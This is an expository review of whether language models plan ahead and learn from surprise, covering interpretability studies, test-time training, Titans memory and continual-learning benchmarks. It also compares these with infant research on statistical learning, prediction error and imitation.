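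A stricter test is whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance. But when Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme, the line's new wording led to that rhyme no better than the original wording did. Both results could be right if these models prepare only the last few words, for example by writing "in the" before "night". Hanna and Ameisen found signs of this short-range planning in a few couplets. In one Google model that Maar and colleagues examined closely, the attention heads that carried the rhyme mattered mostly towards the end of the line.

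The same model can plan in one task and improvise in another. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Its features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. In a programming task, the model sorted a list by the second item in each entry by adding an instruction containing the number 1. A feature for that "1" was active eight tokens before the number, when the model wrote the comma that introduces the instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket without adding the instruction, and the program failed its test.

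In ordinary text, planning seems to reach less far. Ma and Rui trained decoders to guess upcoming tokens from a model's internal activity, but for tokens eight positions ahead, the decoders did no better than guessing from word frequencies. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the distance also depends on the task, with models looking only a few tokens ahead in text from an artificial grammar but further in a path-finding task. The star-graph experiment showed that even in path-finding, next-token training can fail to teach the necessary look-ahead.

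Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may be one reason planning is limited, since the training text supplies "an" even if the model had not planned for "accountant". Reinforcement learning, in which the model continues from its own words, may do more to encourage planning. None of these studies tested the strongest current models, which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning.

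### The same estimate as forecast and plan

During pretraining, a model predicts text that someone else wrote. A poet who wrote "His hunger was like a" may have been working towards "rabbit", so a model that guesses the poet's rhyme at the line break can better predict the words leading up to it.

When the model writes the couplet itself, the same guess about the ending also helps produce that ending. In Claude, "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, which fits either a forecast with two likely outcomes or a plan with an alternative. So we can't tell from evidence of planning whether a model is predicting or acting when it writes, because the same computation can do both. The term "next-token prediction" describes what pretraining rewards but doesn't specify how the model achieves it.

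Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, so the carrot experiment can't show at which stage it learned to plan. Maar and colleagues found planning in base models too, though it was generally weaker than in the versions trained to follow instructions. Nainani and colleagues also found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B planned on some programming tasks, but less successfully than the instruction-trained version.

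## Can a model learn from surprise once its training is over?

A language model's weights don't change when a user writes something to which the model gave a very low probability. Richard Sutton concludes from this that the model never really predicted the user's words. He made this argument in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

In Sutton's view, a language model can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. He regards its next token as an action rather than a forecast of how the world will respond. During a conversation, nothing shows the model what it should have said, so its output has no ground truth. A chess program has ground truth because it wins or loses, and a model of the physical world has it because its predictions can be checked against events. Sutton also holds that a system with a substantive prediction changes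 when the prediction fails, whereas language models, he says, "will not change" after an unexpected reply.

Patel replied that a model will forecast what the user will probably say next if asked. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but said that this would not make it capable of surprise. Patel then pointed to models that start a mathematics problem one way, reject that approach as wrong and try another, as evidence that they adapt within a conversation. Sutton wasn't persuaded. He said later in the interview that if a system kept learning, what it picked up on the job would go "into the weights".

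### Surprise with frozen weights

A base model does predict the user's reply, contrary to Sutton's claim that language models don't. Its training text includes conversations, and pretraining scores its predictions of both speakers' words. The software can compute the same score, or loss, for each word of a user's message. Researchers call this the word's surprisal, and it is high when the model gave the word a low probability. Sutton's claim is more plausible for assistants, because developers often leave the user's words out of the loss in post-training. Nothing in that stage then keeps the model's predictions of users accurate.

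An unexpected word also changes what the model predicts next. Suppose a text records the output of one of two sources. One says "heads" 90 per cent of the time, the other 10 per cent, and both are equally likely to be in use. At the start, "heads" has a probability of 0.5. If the first word is "heads", Bayes' rule gives the first source a probability of

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

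and the forecast for another "heads" becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If "heads" does come again, its surprisal is only 0.20 and the forecast rises slightly, to 0.89. If "tails" comes instead, its surprisal is 1.71 and the forecast drops back to 0.5. The less expected word causes the larger change.

A model can do this with fixed weights because the weights define a rule for turning the text so far into a forecast, and the text has changed. Pretraining can produce such a rule. Among many texts from these two sources, 82 per cent of those that begin with "heads" continue with "heads", so the cross-entropy loss pushes the model's probability of "heads" towards 0.82 in that context and towards 0.5 at the start.

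In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed, who studied under Sutton and co-founded Oak Lab with him, accepts that more context changes a model's state and that the model has already learned to use such new information. Sutton answered the same question by saying that the models' "weights never change."

That is true of most deployed models. Chatbots' memory features don't change it, because the software stores notes about the user in a database and adds them to the prompt. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on an AI news site, compares the model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The comparison also shows a weakness in Sutton's argument. Leonard can still expect one thing, meet another and act on the difference for the next few minutes. He makes predictions, though he can't use their failures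 to make better ones next year. Learning from surprise over a lifetime requires lasting change, but it is strange to require that of every prediction.

### Is in-context learning real learning?

Researchers call this kind of adjustment in-context learning, which means that the text a model is given changes its behaviour without changing its weights. One theory is that in-context learning approximates Bayesian updating, as in the example with two sources. The best evidence comes from small networks, such as those studied by Shai and colleagues, in which internal activity tracked the beliefs that follow from Bayes' rule.

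Large models follow Bayes' rule less closely. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) cites tests on long texts in which models fail to use evidence that is plainly in the prompt. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often gave too much weight to what they had just observed. These results rule out exact use of Bayes' rule, though not a rough approximation to it.

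Even perfect updating can only choose among the possibilities that a model already represents. Suppose a third source alternates between "heads" and "tails". A model that allows only for the original two sources would give "heads" a probability of 0.5, then 0.82, then 0.5 again, and so on. Its average surprisal would be 1.20, worse than the 0.69 it would get by always forecasting 0.5, and more text would not improve its forecasts.

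Another theory is that in-context learning is implicit gradient descent. Suppose a user gives a language model the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks which number goes with 3. A tiny model with a single weight w predicts y as wx. If w starts at zero and the loss for each pair (x, y) is ½(wx − y)², the two gradients are −2 and −8. One step with a learning rate of 0.2 moves w to 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for 3 becomes 6.

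Linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism in most language models, gives the same answer without changing any weights. It multiplies each y by its x and by the new x, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by 0.2, which gives 0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues showed that networks can imitate a few steps of gradient descent in this way.

However, the equivalence is exact only for linear attention. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) relates the usual softmax attention to a different statistical method, which averages over stored examples without fitting any weights. Also, a proof that a network could carry out gradient descent isn't evidence that commercial models do.

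### Training on the text being read

The software can also update the weights while the model reads. Tandon and colleagues use the same rule as in pretraining,

W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇ℓ_t(W_{t−1}),

where W_t stands for the weights after token t, ℓ_t is the cross-entropy loss on that token, and η is the learning rate. Every word of the prompt thus becomes a training example, and less expected words generally cause larger changes. Engineers call this test-time training.

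Tandon and colleagues first tried this method on a network without attention, which could use only the current token to predict the next one. Updating an ordinarily trained network in this way helped only slightly, because ordinary training optimizes weights to work well as they are, not after further updates. They therefore included the updates in the training itself. For each training text, they ran the updates and then adjusted the starting weights to lower the resulting loss. After this training, the network stored information from earlier tokens in its weights and did almost as well over 128 tokens as a network with full attention.

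The full version combines attention over about the last 8,000 tokens with weight updates after about every 1,000. The updates change only some components in the last quarter of the network's layers, and each of these layers has an extra fixed component to protect what the model learned in pretraining. In a model with 3 billion weights, this gave a slightly lower loss than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at that length.

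The updated model was poor at exact recall in long texts. When a passkey was hidden in a text of 128,000 tokens, a model with full attention retrieved it 99 per cent of the time, and the updated model only 6 per cent. In a text of 8,000 tokens, which both models' attention covered completely, both always retrieved it. The updates seem to preserve the gist of a text and lose the details, much as a person remembers what a lecture was about but not its opening words.

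The model also trains on its own output once it has written enough to fill a batch. With plain sampling, these updates cancel on average, as they do in pretraining when a model's probabilities already match the text. If the software always picks the most probable token, every update makes that token more likely, although nothing outside the model has confirmed the choice. Sutton's point about ground truth holds here, because an unlikely word can teach a model something about the world only if the world or a person helped determine which word appeared.

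Ouyang and colleagues designed a method that needs less computation and works on existing models after some additional pretraining. The software adjusts one matrix in each of several layers, rather than following the full gradient, so that the activity at each token leads more directly to the model's internal state at the next. In four models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, scores on a set of long-text tests rose by 2.9 to 4.1 points. Two of the models gained 3.7 and 5.6 points on questions about real documents. The software restores the original weights after every answer, so the changes don't carry over to the next user.

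### A memory driven by surprise

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, built surprise into the design of the network. Titans is a family of Google models that combine attention over recent text with a separate memory, itself a small neural network whose weights change as the model reads. For each token x_t, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key k_t and a value v_t, and the memory should return the value when it receives the key. Its loss is the squared error

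ℓ(M; x_t) = ‖M(k_t) − v_t‖²,

and the update rule is

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t),

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t.

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "momentary surprise" because it is large when the memory's answer is far from the correct value. The number θ_t sets the weight given to that surprise. S_t also includes some of the surprise from earlier tokens, and η_t sets how much. α_t sets how much of the old memory fades. The model computes θ_t, η_t and α_t from the text.

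Suppose the memory is a single number, 0.2, the key is 1 and the correct value is 1. The memory then returns 0.2, and the gradient is 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6. With θ at 0.1 and no fading or earlier surprise, the memory rises by 0.16 to 0.36. If the next token's value matches what the memory returns, its gradient is zero. But with η at 0.5, half of the earlier surprise carries over, and the memory rises by another 0.08. This helps because important information often comes just after a surprising event. Without the carry-over, the memory would store the surprising event and little of what follows.

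This surprise depends on how well the memory links a key to a value, both of which come from the token the model has just read. It differs from surprisal because it doesn't involve predicting the next word. An improbable word may leave the memory almost unchanged if its key already produces the right value.

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with up to 760 million weights. At that size, an ordinary transformer had a perplexity of 25.2 on Wikipedia text, and the three designs that combine the memory with attention had between 18.6 and 19.9. The best earlier hybrid in the comparison also had 19.9, so much of the gain over the transformer doesn't depend on Titans' particular memory. Changing one part of the memory at a time gave these results, without attention:

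| | Perplexity | Accuracy on long texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete memory | 27.0 | 92.7 |
| Without fading | 29.0 | 85.6 |
| Without earlier surprise | 29.0 | 87.1 |
| With a linear memory | 28.5 | 85.3 |

The Google team had not released its code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) wrote their own small version for *Titans Revisited*. Adding the memory improved its results in most comparisons with attention alone. They then froze the rest of the network and let only the memory keep learning from new news articles. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and it slowly fell with further training. They suggest that the frozen parts could no longer use what the memory stored. This test was harder than the original one, because Behrouz and colleagues had trained the memory and the rest of the network together and used the memory to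 follow a single text.

Little in either study resembles a model that improves from month to month. *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up to Titans, notes that skills don't normally carry over once the memory is cleared, so it prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test-time training".

### Continual learning in late 2026

Continual learning means improving through experience while keeping earlier abilities. Developers of commercial models mostly do it in stages, collecting feedback, training a new version, testing it and then releasing it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that the model isn't learning while users are talking to it. Safety testing depends on this, because it means that testers examine the same version that people use.

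The programming tool Cursor is a partial exception. According to Javed, its developers regularly update the models behind it with data from many users at once. Updating a model after every single example would be closer to what Sutton wants, but it tends to destroy what the model has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers it "totally curable". He would give each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely move when a new example comes in, and would keep adding new units with random weights so that the network can keep learning. Javed doubts that one could add these methods to an existing model, because the learning rates themselves have to be learned from the start. Oak Lab plans to test this approach over the next few years, so there is no large language model yet to judge it by.

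*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight existing methods on one Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. The model had to learn to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. A method that only rewrote the prompt raised the finance score by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all the gain disappeared after the biology stage. Fine-tuning that also pulled the model towards its previous version was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels. On facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, reinforcement learning worked best, though it was sensitive to errors in the reward. A form of test-time training that resets after each input added little on new tasks.

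Most agents still rely on fixed weights and stored notes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested 17 such systems on 120 sequences of professional assignments. Each sequence has five levels, and later levels build on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of the sequences. Detailed feedback and a second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. These scores reflect general ability as well as learning, since an agent can also fail a level because the work is hard.

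Asawa and colleagues tried to separate the two by measuring how much a system gains from experience. Leaving past experience in the prompt worked better than software designed to manage an agent's memory. *AhaBench* (2026) keeps the later test the same and varies the experience before it. Experience helped some models, most clearly Qwen 3.6 Plus, which gained 12.6 points over attempts without it. But every model lost much of the improvement it had shown while hints were available. In another part of the benchmark, models learned a new computation from an explanation and code. When the researchers withheld these, accuracy on new examples fell by 32 to 90 points, and four models solved at most 6 per cent of the tasks. So the models could learn a new method from a text, but mostly couldn't work it out from the remaining material.

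Opinions differ on what models still need in order to learn after training. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better notes, summaries and use of long prompts will be quite useful by 2027 without any change to the weights. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that methods for updating the weights may be closer than people think, which would matter for safety research that assumes the weights stay fixed.

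### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in March 2026 that notes and longer prompts can't replace learning in the weights, and that training a model to imitate learners won't solve the problem. He distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. No system of notes would let a 15-year-old perform like a 35-year-old expert without the twenty years of learning.

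Byrnes's main example is a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, starting from random weights and improving over a million steps. Developers train a transformer on the whole process to predict the program's next move, then freeze its weights and let it play. The transformer might imitate the program well at any one stage, but to imitate the improvement, it would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight changes using only its temporary internal activity. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this by finding the learning algorithm and running it, but a transformer can only learn the closest match that fixed weights allow. Byrnes thinks this would still be true if the transformer wrote out its reasoning, even over 10,000 forward passes.

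On this view, the same is true of imitating people. A language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying an area of mathematics, because its training text includes writing by people at both stages. But it can't imitate the month of study in a way that would extend to years of work in a field that doesn't yet exist. Byrnes accepts that models may reproduce short stretches of learning, and doesn't conclude that they are unintelligent or can never become superintelligent.

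One commenter objected that in-context learning may approximate Bayesian learning well until it runs out of capacity, so a system could learn something new in context, write training examples about it and train on them. Byrnes answered that Bayesian inference is only as good as the possibilities it considers, and that the right possibility here is far outside what a transformer can represent. If the cycle of writing and training did work, the learning would come from the code that runs the training, not from imitation.

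Another commenter described an agent that records facts in a database and looks them up later. The agent's weights are fixed, but it could in principle accumulate the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. The commenter said it was arbitrary to deny that this is learning. A third pointed to work that the company Sakana published in February 2026, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of weight changes for the language model. Byrnes said neither was what he meant by continual learning.

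The two-source example shows that imitation can produce a limited kind of learner. A model trained only to predict the two sources' output would learn to work out which source it was reading, and would fail if the source alternated. A large language model has a far larger range of possibilities to choose from, and nobody has measured its limits. Byrnes offers a thought experiment, and cites no test of a current model that was given a whole new field to learn. His argument also applies only while the weights are frozen. If a model's developers kept training it on what happened after it acted, Byrnes would count the result as learning, and an unexpected reply could then change the weights, as Sutton demands.

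## Do infants learn by predicting?

Sutton gives animals and children as examples of learners that do change when a prediction fails. But "infants learn by predicting" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that infants pick up regularities in what they see and hear. A stronger one is that they use those regularities to form expectations about what comes next. The strongest is that errors in those expectations cause the learning, as they do in pretraining. Many studies support one of these claims but do not settle the stronger ones.

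### Finding words in a stream of syllables

Speakers rarely pause between words, so infants have to work out where each word begins and ends. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) asked whether 8-month-olds could do this from the order of syllables alone. For two minutes, the infants heard a synthetic voice say four invented words, including "bidaku" and "padoti", in random order and in a monotone. *Statistical learning beyond words in human neonates* describes the remaining cue as transitional probability.

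The transitional probability of a pair of syllables is the number of times the pair occurs divided by the number of times its first syllable occurs. *Speaker Input Variability Does Not Explain Why Larger Populations Have Simpler Languages* gives the example of "baby", whose first syllable also occurs in "bacon" and "obey the", so the second syllable follows it only some of the time. In the invented language, "da" always followed "bi", which gives a probability of 1. The syllable "ku" ended a word, and any of the other three words could come next, so "pa", which began one of them, followed "ku" a third of the time.

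In the test, the infants could keep a recording playing by looking towards it. One group of 24 heard the invented words and the same syllables in a new order. Another 24 heard the words and "part-words", which joined the end of one word to the beginning of the next. Both groups listened nearly a second longer, out of about eight seconds, to the items that were not words, so the infants could tell the difference.

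The infants might simply have counted pairs, since they heard "bida" three times as often as "kupa". In a later experiment, which *Structured Sequence Learning* also describes, Aslin and colleagues removed this difference by making two of the four words twice as common as the others:

| Experiment | Pair of syllables | First syllable heard | Pair heard | Transitional probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
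| 1996 | Inside a word | 45 times | 45 times | 1 |
| 1996 | Across two words | 45 times | About 15 times | 1/3 |
| Later | Inside a rare word | 45 times | 45 times | 1 |
| Later | Across the two common words | 90 times | About 45 times | 1/2 |

The infants still distinguished the rare words from the part-words, although they had heard both equally often. *Statistical language learning in neonates revealed by event-related brain potentials* reports that even newborns can find words in such a stream, based on electrical brain responses in two groups of 15 infants, nearly all at most two days old. However, the cue in that study could have been either transitional probabilities or simple pair counts.

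These experiments show that infants pick up regularities. A network trained to predict the next syllable would learn the same probabilities. In the 1996 stream, its loss would be zero inside words and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 at each boundary. But the tests measured how infants reacted to whole items afterwards, so they don't show that the infants expected "da" before they heard it.

On a rival account, infants store chunks without predicting anything. Perruchet and Vinter's 1998 computer model PARSER stores small groups of syllables at random. A group grows stronger whenever it recurs and otherwise fades. Groups that lie inside a word recur more often than groups that cross a word boundary, so after a while most of the remaining groups are words.

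The two accounts differ on how infants should treat new sequences whose neighbouring parts follow one another with familiar probabilities. An infant who had learned only the probabilities should treat such a sequence as familiar. Slone and Johnson (2018) tested 8-month-olds with sequences of pictures, and the infants told these false sequences from the real ones, which favours the chunking account. Neither account implies that infants store whatever is most predictable in real speech. *Children Probably Store Short Rather Than Frequent or Predictable Chunks* used recordings of adults talking to children to forecast when children learn particular words. Short utterances gave better forecasts than frequent or predictable ones, though the effect was small.

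### Expecting a picture that never appears

If an infant's brain reacts to something that fails to happen, the reaction must come from an expectation. Emberson, Richards and Aslin (2015) taught 6-month-olds that certain sounds came with certain pictures, then sometimes played a sound without its picture. They measured blood oxygen in the brain by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. According to *Predictive brain signals mediate association between shared reading and expressive vocabulary*, the visual cortex responded strongly when the picture was missing, but only in infants who had learned to expect it from the sound, so the sound alone didn't cause the response. In Princeton University's *Infants use expectations to shape their brains* (2015), Emberson remarked on how quickly the babies' experience changed the way different brain areas responded.

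Xiao, Robertson and Emberson (2025), in *Evidence of Top‐Down Sensory Prediction in Neonates Within 2 Days of Birth*, found the same effect in 16 newborns between 11 and 56 hours old. The infants slept in a relative's arms while a woman's voice said "ba" and a light shone on their closed eyelids. After about seven minutes, the researchers mixed in blocks of the voice without the light, and the infants' visual cortex still responded. A second experiment showed that this response depended on learning the link between sound and light. The sample was small, and the visual measurements came from only two positions on the head.

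A response to a missing picture supports the claim that infants form expectations. The response could reflect the expected picture or a signal that something is missing. In a language model, these would correspond to the next-token distribution and the loss. *Neural dynamics of prediction and surprise in infants* separated the two in time. In the study, 28 infants aged 12 months heard one sound that usually came before a face and another that usually came before a flower. Their brains responded more strongly to expected pictures in the first moments after a picture appeared, and more strongly to surprising pictures later.

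It is harder to show whether such expectations help infants develop. Emberson, Boldin and colleagues, in *Deficits in Top-Down Sensory Prediction in Infants At Risk*, argue that this would require evidence that early problems with prediction change a child's later development. They tested infants born prematurely, who often have language delays, and found no response to the missing picture at 6 months of corrected age. But prematurity affects much else, so the delays may have other causes. Infants born at term who had a stronger response at 6 months tended to have a larger spoken vocabulary at 12 and 18 months. *More efficient formation of longer-term representations for word forms at birth* reports a similar correlation between newborns' brain responses to unexpected endings of newly learned words and the length of their utterances at age two. A general difference in how well infants learn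 could explain both correlations.

### Infants choose what they learn from

In pretraining, the software scores the model's prediction of every token, even when the token is obvious or impossible to predict, but infants can look away from what they are shown. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) used when infants looked away to measure which events hold their attention. They showed 42 infants, aged 7 to 8 months, a cartoon box that opened repeatedly. A toy was inside on some openings but not others, and the sequence ended when the infant looked away for a second.

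A simple statistical model estimated how surprising each event was. It starts with one imaginary sighting of each outcome and adds the real ones. If the toy has appeared four times out of four, the model gives it a probability of 5/6 of appearing again and 1/6 of being absent. In bits (base-2 logarithms), the surprisals of these events are 0.26 and 2.58. Infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and least likely at about 1.25 bits, a probability of 0.42. The effect was small, but it was larger in a second experiment with 30 infants and three boxes, where the infants also kept track of which toy tended to follow which.

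*Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* gives a reason why it is sensible not to always seek the greatest surprise. A learner that did would get stuck on random events, such as the pattern of raindrops on a window, which nobody can learn to predict. Kidd and colleagues found support for the claim that infants form graded expectations, but they didn't test whether infants learned more from the events they watched longest.

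### Learning more after an impossible event

Stahl and Feigenson (2015) tested learning in 110 infants aged 11 months in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*. In the first experiment, 40 infants watched either an ordinary event or a trick. For example, a toy car rolled behind a screen towards a wall. The screen then rose to show that the wall had stopped the car or, in the trick, that the car had apparently passed through it. Every infant had ten seconds to look at the result, so those who saw the trick didn't get a longer view. The experimenter then moved the car up and down while it seemed to squeak. Finally, the car and another toy moved together while the squeak played, and the researchers measured how much more the infants looked at the car than they had in silence.

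Infants who had seen the impossible event linked the squeak to the toy car, but those who had seen the ordinary event showed no sign of having learned the link. Further experiments ruled out two simpler explanations. The infants weren't just fascinated by the car, because a new sound didn't draw their eyes to it. Nor had the impossible event made them more alert to everything, because they didn't learn the link when the experimenter then demonstrated the squeak with a different toy.

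In the last experiment, another 40 infants could play with the toys. Those who had seen a toy pass through a wall tended to bang it, which tests whether it is solid. Those who had seen a toy hover tended to drop it, which tests whether it falls. Perez and Feigenson (2022) cite similar behaviour in Sim and Xu's 2017 study of 13-month-olds. The infants spent longer reaching into a box of balls of many colours if an apparently random handful from it had all been the same colour.

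This is the best evidence that surprise causes learning in infancy, because the experimenters chose which infants to surprise. But a language model learns from error differently, since its error is about the same thing it learns, which is what token comes next. An infant's error about walls contains no information about squeaking, so surprise seems to determine what the infant learns about, while some other process does the learning. The Titans memory is partly similar in that it carries surprise over to whatever comes next, but the infants' extra learning was limited to the object that had surprised them.

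The groups in these experiments had only ten infants each. Feigenson's laboratory has since reported better learning after surprise in a 2017 study of young children and a 2025 study of violated social expectations, both listed in Lab for Child Development's *Surprise-Induced Learning*. Evidence from elsewhere that such violations surprise infants is less consistent. In *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025) measured whether the pupils of 21 infants aged 9 to 10 months widened, as they should in surprise. They fixed their analysis in advance and found no clear response across four kinds of violation, including impossible numbers and objects passing through solid barriers. With so few infants, the study could have missed a modest effect, and pupil size may be a poorer measure than looking time.

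Infants can also revise an expectation without making the error themselves. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Wu, Merrick and Gweon (2024) tested 156 infants aged 12 to 18 months. An adult drew a ball from a box of red and white balls and looked at it before showing it to the infant. When the adult looked unsurprised, infants stared longer at a ball of the rarer colour, as they usually do. When the adult looked surprised, this preference disappeared or even reversed, as though the infants now expected an unlikely colour.

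### Do wrong guesses teach words and grammar?

Error-driven learning could explain how children stop saying "mouses" although adults seldom correct them. A child who expects "mouses" but hears "mice" can use the error to weaken the first form and strengthen the second. *Learning to predict or predicting to learn?* (Rabagliati, Gambi and Pickering, 2016) reviews models in which this kind of learning works. One is a small network that Jeffrey Elman trained in 1990 to predict the next word of simple sentences. It learned to group words into something like nouns and verbs.

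Rabagliati and colleagues doubt that studies have shown children learn from prediction errors. For "mice" to produce a useful error, a child must have expected the sound "mouses". If the child expected only a word meaning several mice, then "mice" fits and there is no error. Children could also learn without predicting, if hearing "mice" often enough leads them to conclude that this meaning already has a word.

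Eye movements suggest that 2-year-olds anticipate words. On hearing "The boy eats the big", they look at a picture of a cake before anyone says "cake". But they may only be choosing the picture that best suits "eats", without having predicted the word. The effect appeared only in children with larger spoken vocabularies, which could mean that prediction helps children learn words or that knowing more words makes prediction possible. Prediction might also help learning indirectly, by making listening faster and leaving more time for whatever is new. Kray (2024), in *The role of prediction error in the development of language learning*, adds that theories of prediction rest mainly on evidence from young adults, who already know their language.

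Reuter, Borovsky and Lew-Williams, in *Predict and Redirect* (2019), looked for a direct link between prediction errors and word learning in 56 children aged 3 to 5. For example, a child saw a spoon and an unfamiliar object, and heard "Yummy! Let's eat soup. I'll stir it with a cheem." An eye tracker recorded whether the child looked at the spoon first and then switched to the unfamiliar object on hearing "cheem". The children who did this most clearly recognised the new words best afterwards, with a correlation of 0.43. Neither looking at the spoon first nor switching to the unfamiliar object was related to learning by itself.

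Overall, though, the children learned better from neutral sentences such as "Take a look at the cheem". After the sentences that led them to expect a familiar word, they scored no better than chance on average. Reuter and colleagues suggest that the neutral sentences left children free to look at the new object from the start.

Gambi, Lelonkiewicz and Crepaldi (2024), in *Do Children (and Adults) Benefit From a Prediction Error Boost*, point out that this is the opposite of what error-based theories predict. A child who strongly expects "spoon" might also take "cheem" to be another word for a spoon. An earlier experiment, *Prediction error boosts retention of novel words in adults*, dealt with this by leaving out the trials on which children chose the familiar object. Two groups of about 80 children aged 2 to 4 still gained nothing from stronger wrong expectations, although adults did. Gambi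 and colleagues then tested 107 Italian children aged 5 to 10. The children saw a strange fruit next to either an apple or a car, and heard that a character would eat something with a new name. When the apple was there, they could expect to hear it named. Again there was little sign that a larger error helped, and this time two groups of adults, 126 people in all, didn't show the effect either.

These results are evidence against the idea that a bigger surprise makes a new word stick, but weaker evidence against the kind of learning language models do. In pretraining, the gradient of the loss with respect to the true token's score is that token's probability minus 1. A child can't expect a word they have never heard, so the probability of "cheem" is close to zero, and the push towards it close to its maximum, whether or not the child expected "spoon". Only the push away from "spoon" differs.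 A single hearing is also an odd test of a method that makes a tiny correction after each of a vast number of errors.

Grammar allows a better test, because the child already knows both forms. English speakers can say "The boy took the girl a book" or "The boy took a book to the girl". In recordings of adults and children, "take" appeared in the first form 15 per cent of the time when it described a transfer, while "show" did so 93 per cent of the time. By the same formula, hearing the first form should push a learner towards it with a strength of 0.85 after "take" and 0.07 after "show".

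Fazekas, Jessop and colleagues (2020), in *Do children learn from their prediction mistakes?*, tested 72 children aged 5 to 6 and 72 adults. Participants described cartoons, heard 16 sentences, and then described more cartoons using different verbs. The sentences they heard took two forms, one always paired with verbs that favour it and the other always with verbs that don't. If prediction errors drive learning, people should then shift towards the form they had heard with the unsuitable verbs. They did so in the planned analysis of children and adults together, but neither group showed a significant shift alone. The researchers then excluded participants who had used only one form at the start and so could shift in only one direction. The remaining 58 children showed a significant shift of about 8 percentage points, while the remaining adults' shift of about 3 points was not significant.

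Under the theory, a surprising sentence should also affect the next sentence a child says. An earlier study had found this effect, but Fazekas and colleagues didn't find it in children. The result that best fits error-driven learning is also modest, and for children alone it depends on an analysis added later.

### Babbling with an audience

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said that infants learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and that imitation adds at most a little to trial and error and prediction. Nobody shows infants how to move their eyes. They may want to make a sound they have heard, he said, but they have no examples of the actions that produce it. A baby who hears "ba" doesn't receive the commands that the speaker's brain sent to the lips. A language model doesn't have this problem, because it learns from the same tokens it has to produce.

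Goldstein, King and West (2003) showed that infants can improve their babbling by trial and error. They asked the mothers of 30 infants aged 8 months to smile, move closer and touch their baby. Some mothers did so straight after each sound the baby made, and the others did so equally often but at unrelated times. Babies who got an immediate response soon produced more speech-like sounds. The mothers' responses contained no speech to copy, so this learning is more like training with rewards than like pretraining.

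Goldstein and Schwade (2008) added examples of speech to the mothers' responses. In the experiment, with 60 infants aged nine and a half months, some mothers responded with vowels and others with words that alternated consonants and vowels. Again, half of the mothers in each group spoke just after their baby babbled, and the other half spoke at times taken from a different baby's session. When the replies were immediate, infants who heard vowels began to produce more full vowels, and infants who heard words began to produce more syllables with consonants. They adopted the pattern without copying the particular sounds. Infants who heard the same kinds of speech on another baby's schedule didn't change their babbling in this way.

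Hearing examples was therefore not enough within these short sessions, which supports Sutton. But rewards alone can't explain why the babbling moved towards whatever pattern the mother used. Her reply seems to have worked both as a reward and as an example, and it came just after the infant's own attempt. In Ortega and colleagues' remedy for self-delusion, the model likewise receives the expert's example after it has acted.

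### What infants copy, and when

Meltzoff and Moore reported in 1977 that infants two to three weeks old stick out their tongues when an adult does. If so, infants can imitate before they have had much chance to learn by trial and error. Many later studies replicated the finding, but many others did not. Critics suggest that young infants stick out their tongues at anything interesting. Susan Jones found that music also makes 4-week-olds do this.

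Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 infants for imitation of 11 actions at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks. The infants made each gesture as often after a different display as after the matching one. Meltzoff and colleagues (2018) replied that the procedure was unsuitable for newborns, and that the same data did show imitation of tongue movements. Davis and colleagues (2021) combined 336 published results and found a clear imitation effect on average. None of the 13 differences in method they examined could explain why results varied so much, but which research group ran the study could. They concluded that either some groups use effective methods that nobody has identified, or the effect comes from flexible choices in collecting and analysing the data.

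Newborn imitation is thus too uncertain to use against Sutton, and evidence from slightly older infants favours him. Jones (2007) asked the parents of 162 infants aged 6 to 20 months to demonstrate eight simple behaviours. At 6 months the infants didn't reliably copy any of them, and they began to copy different behaviours at different ages. A single inborn ability to imitate would not produce that pattern.

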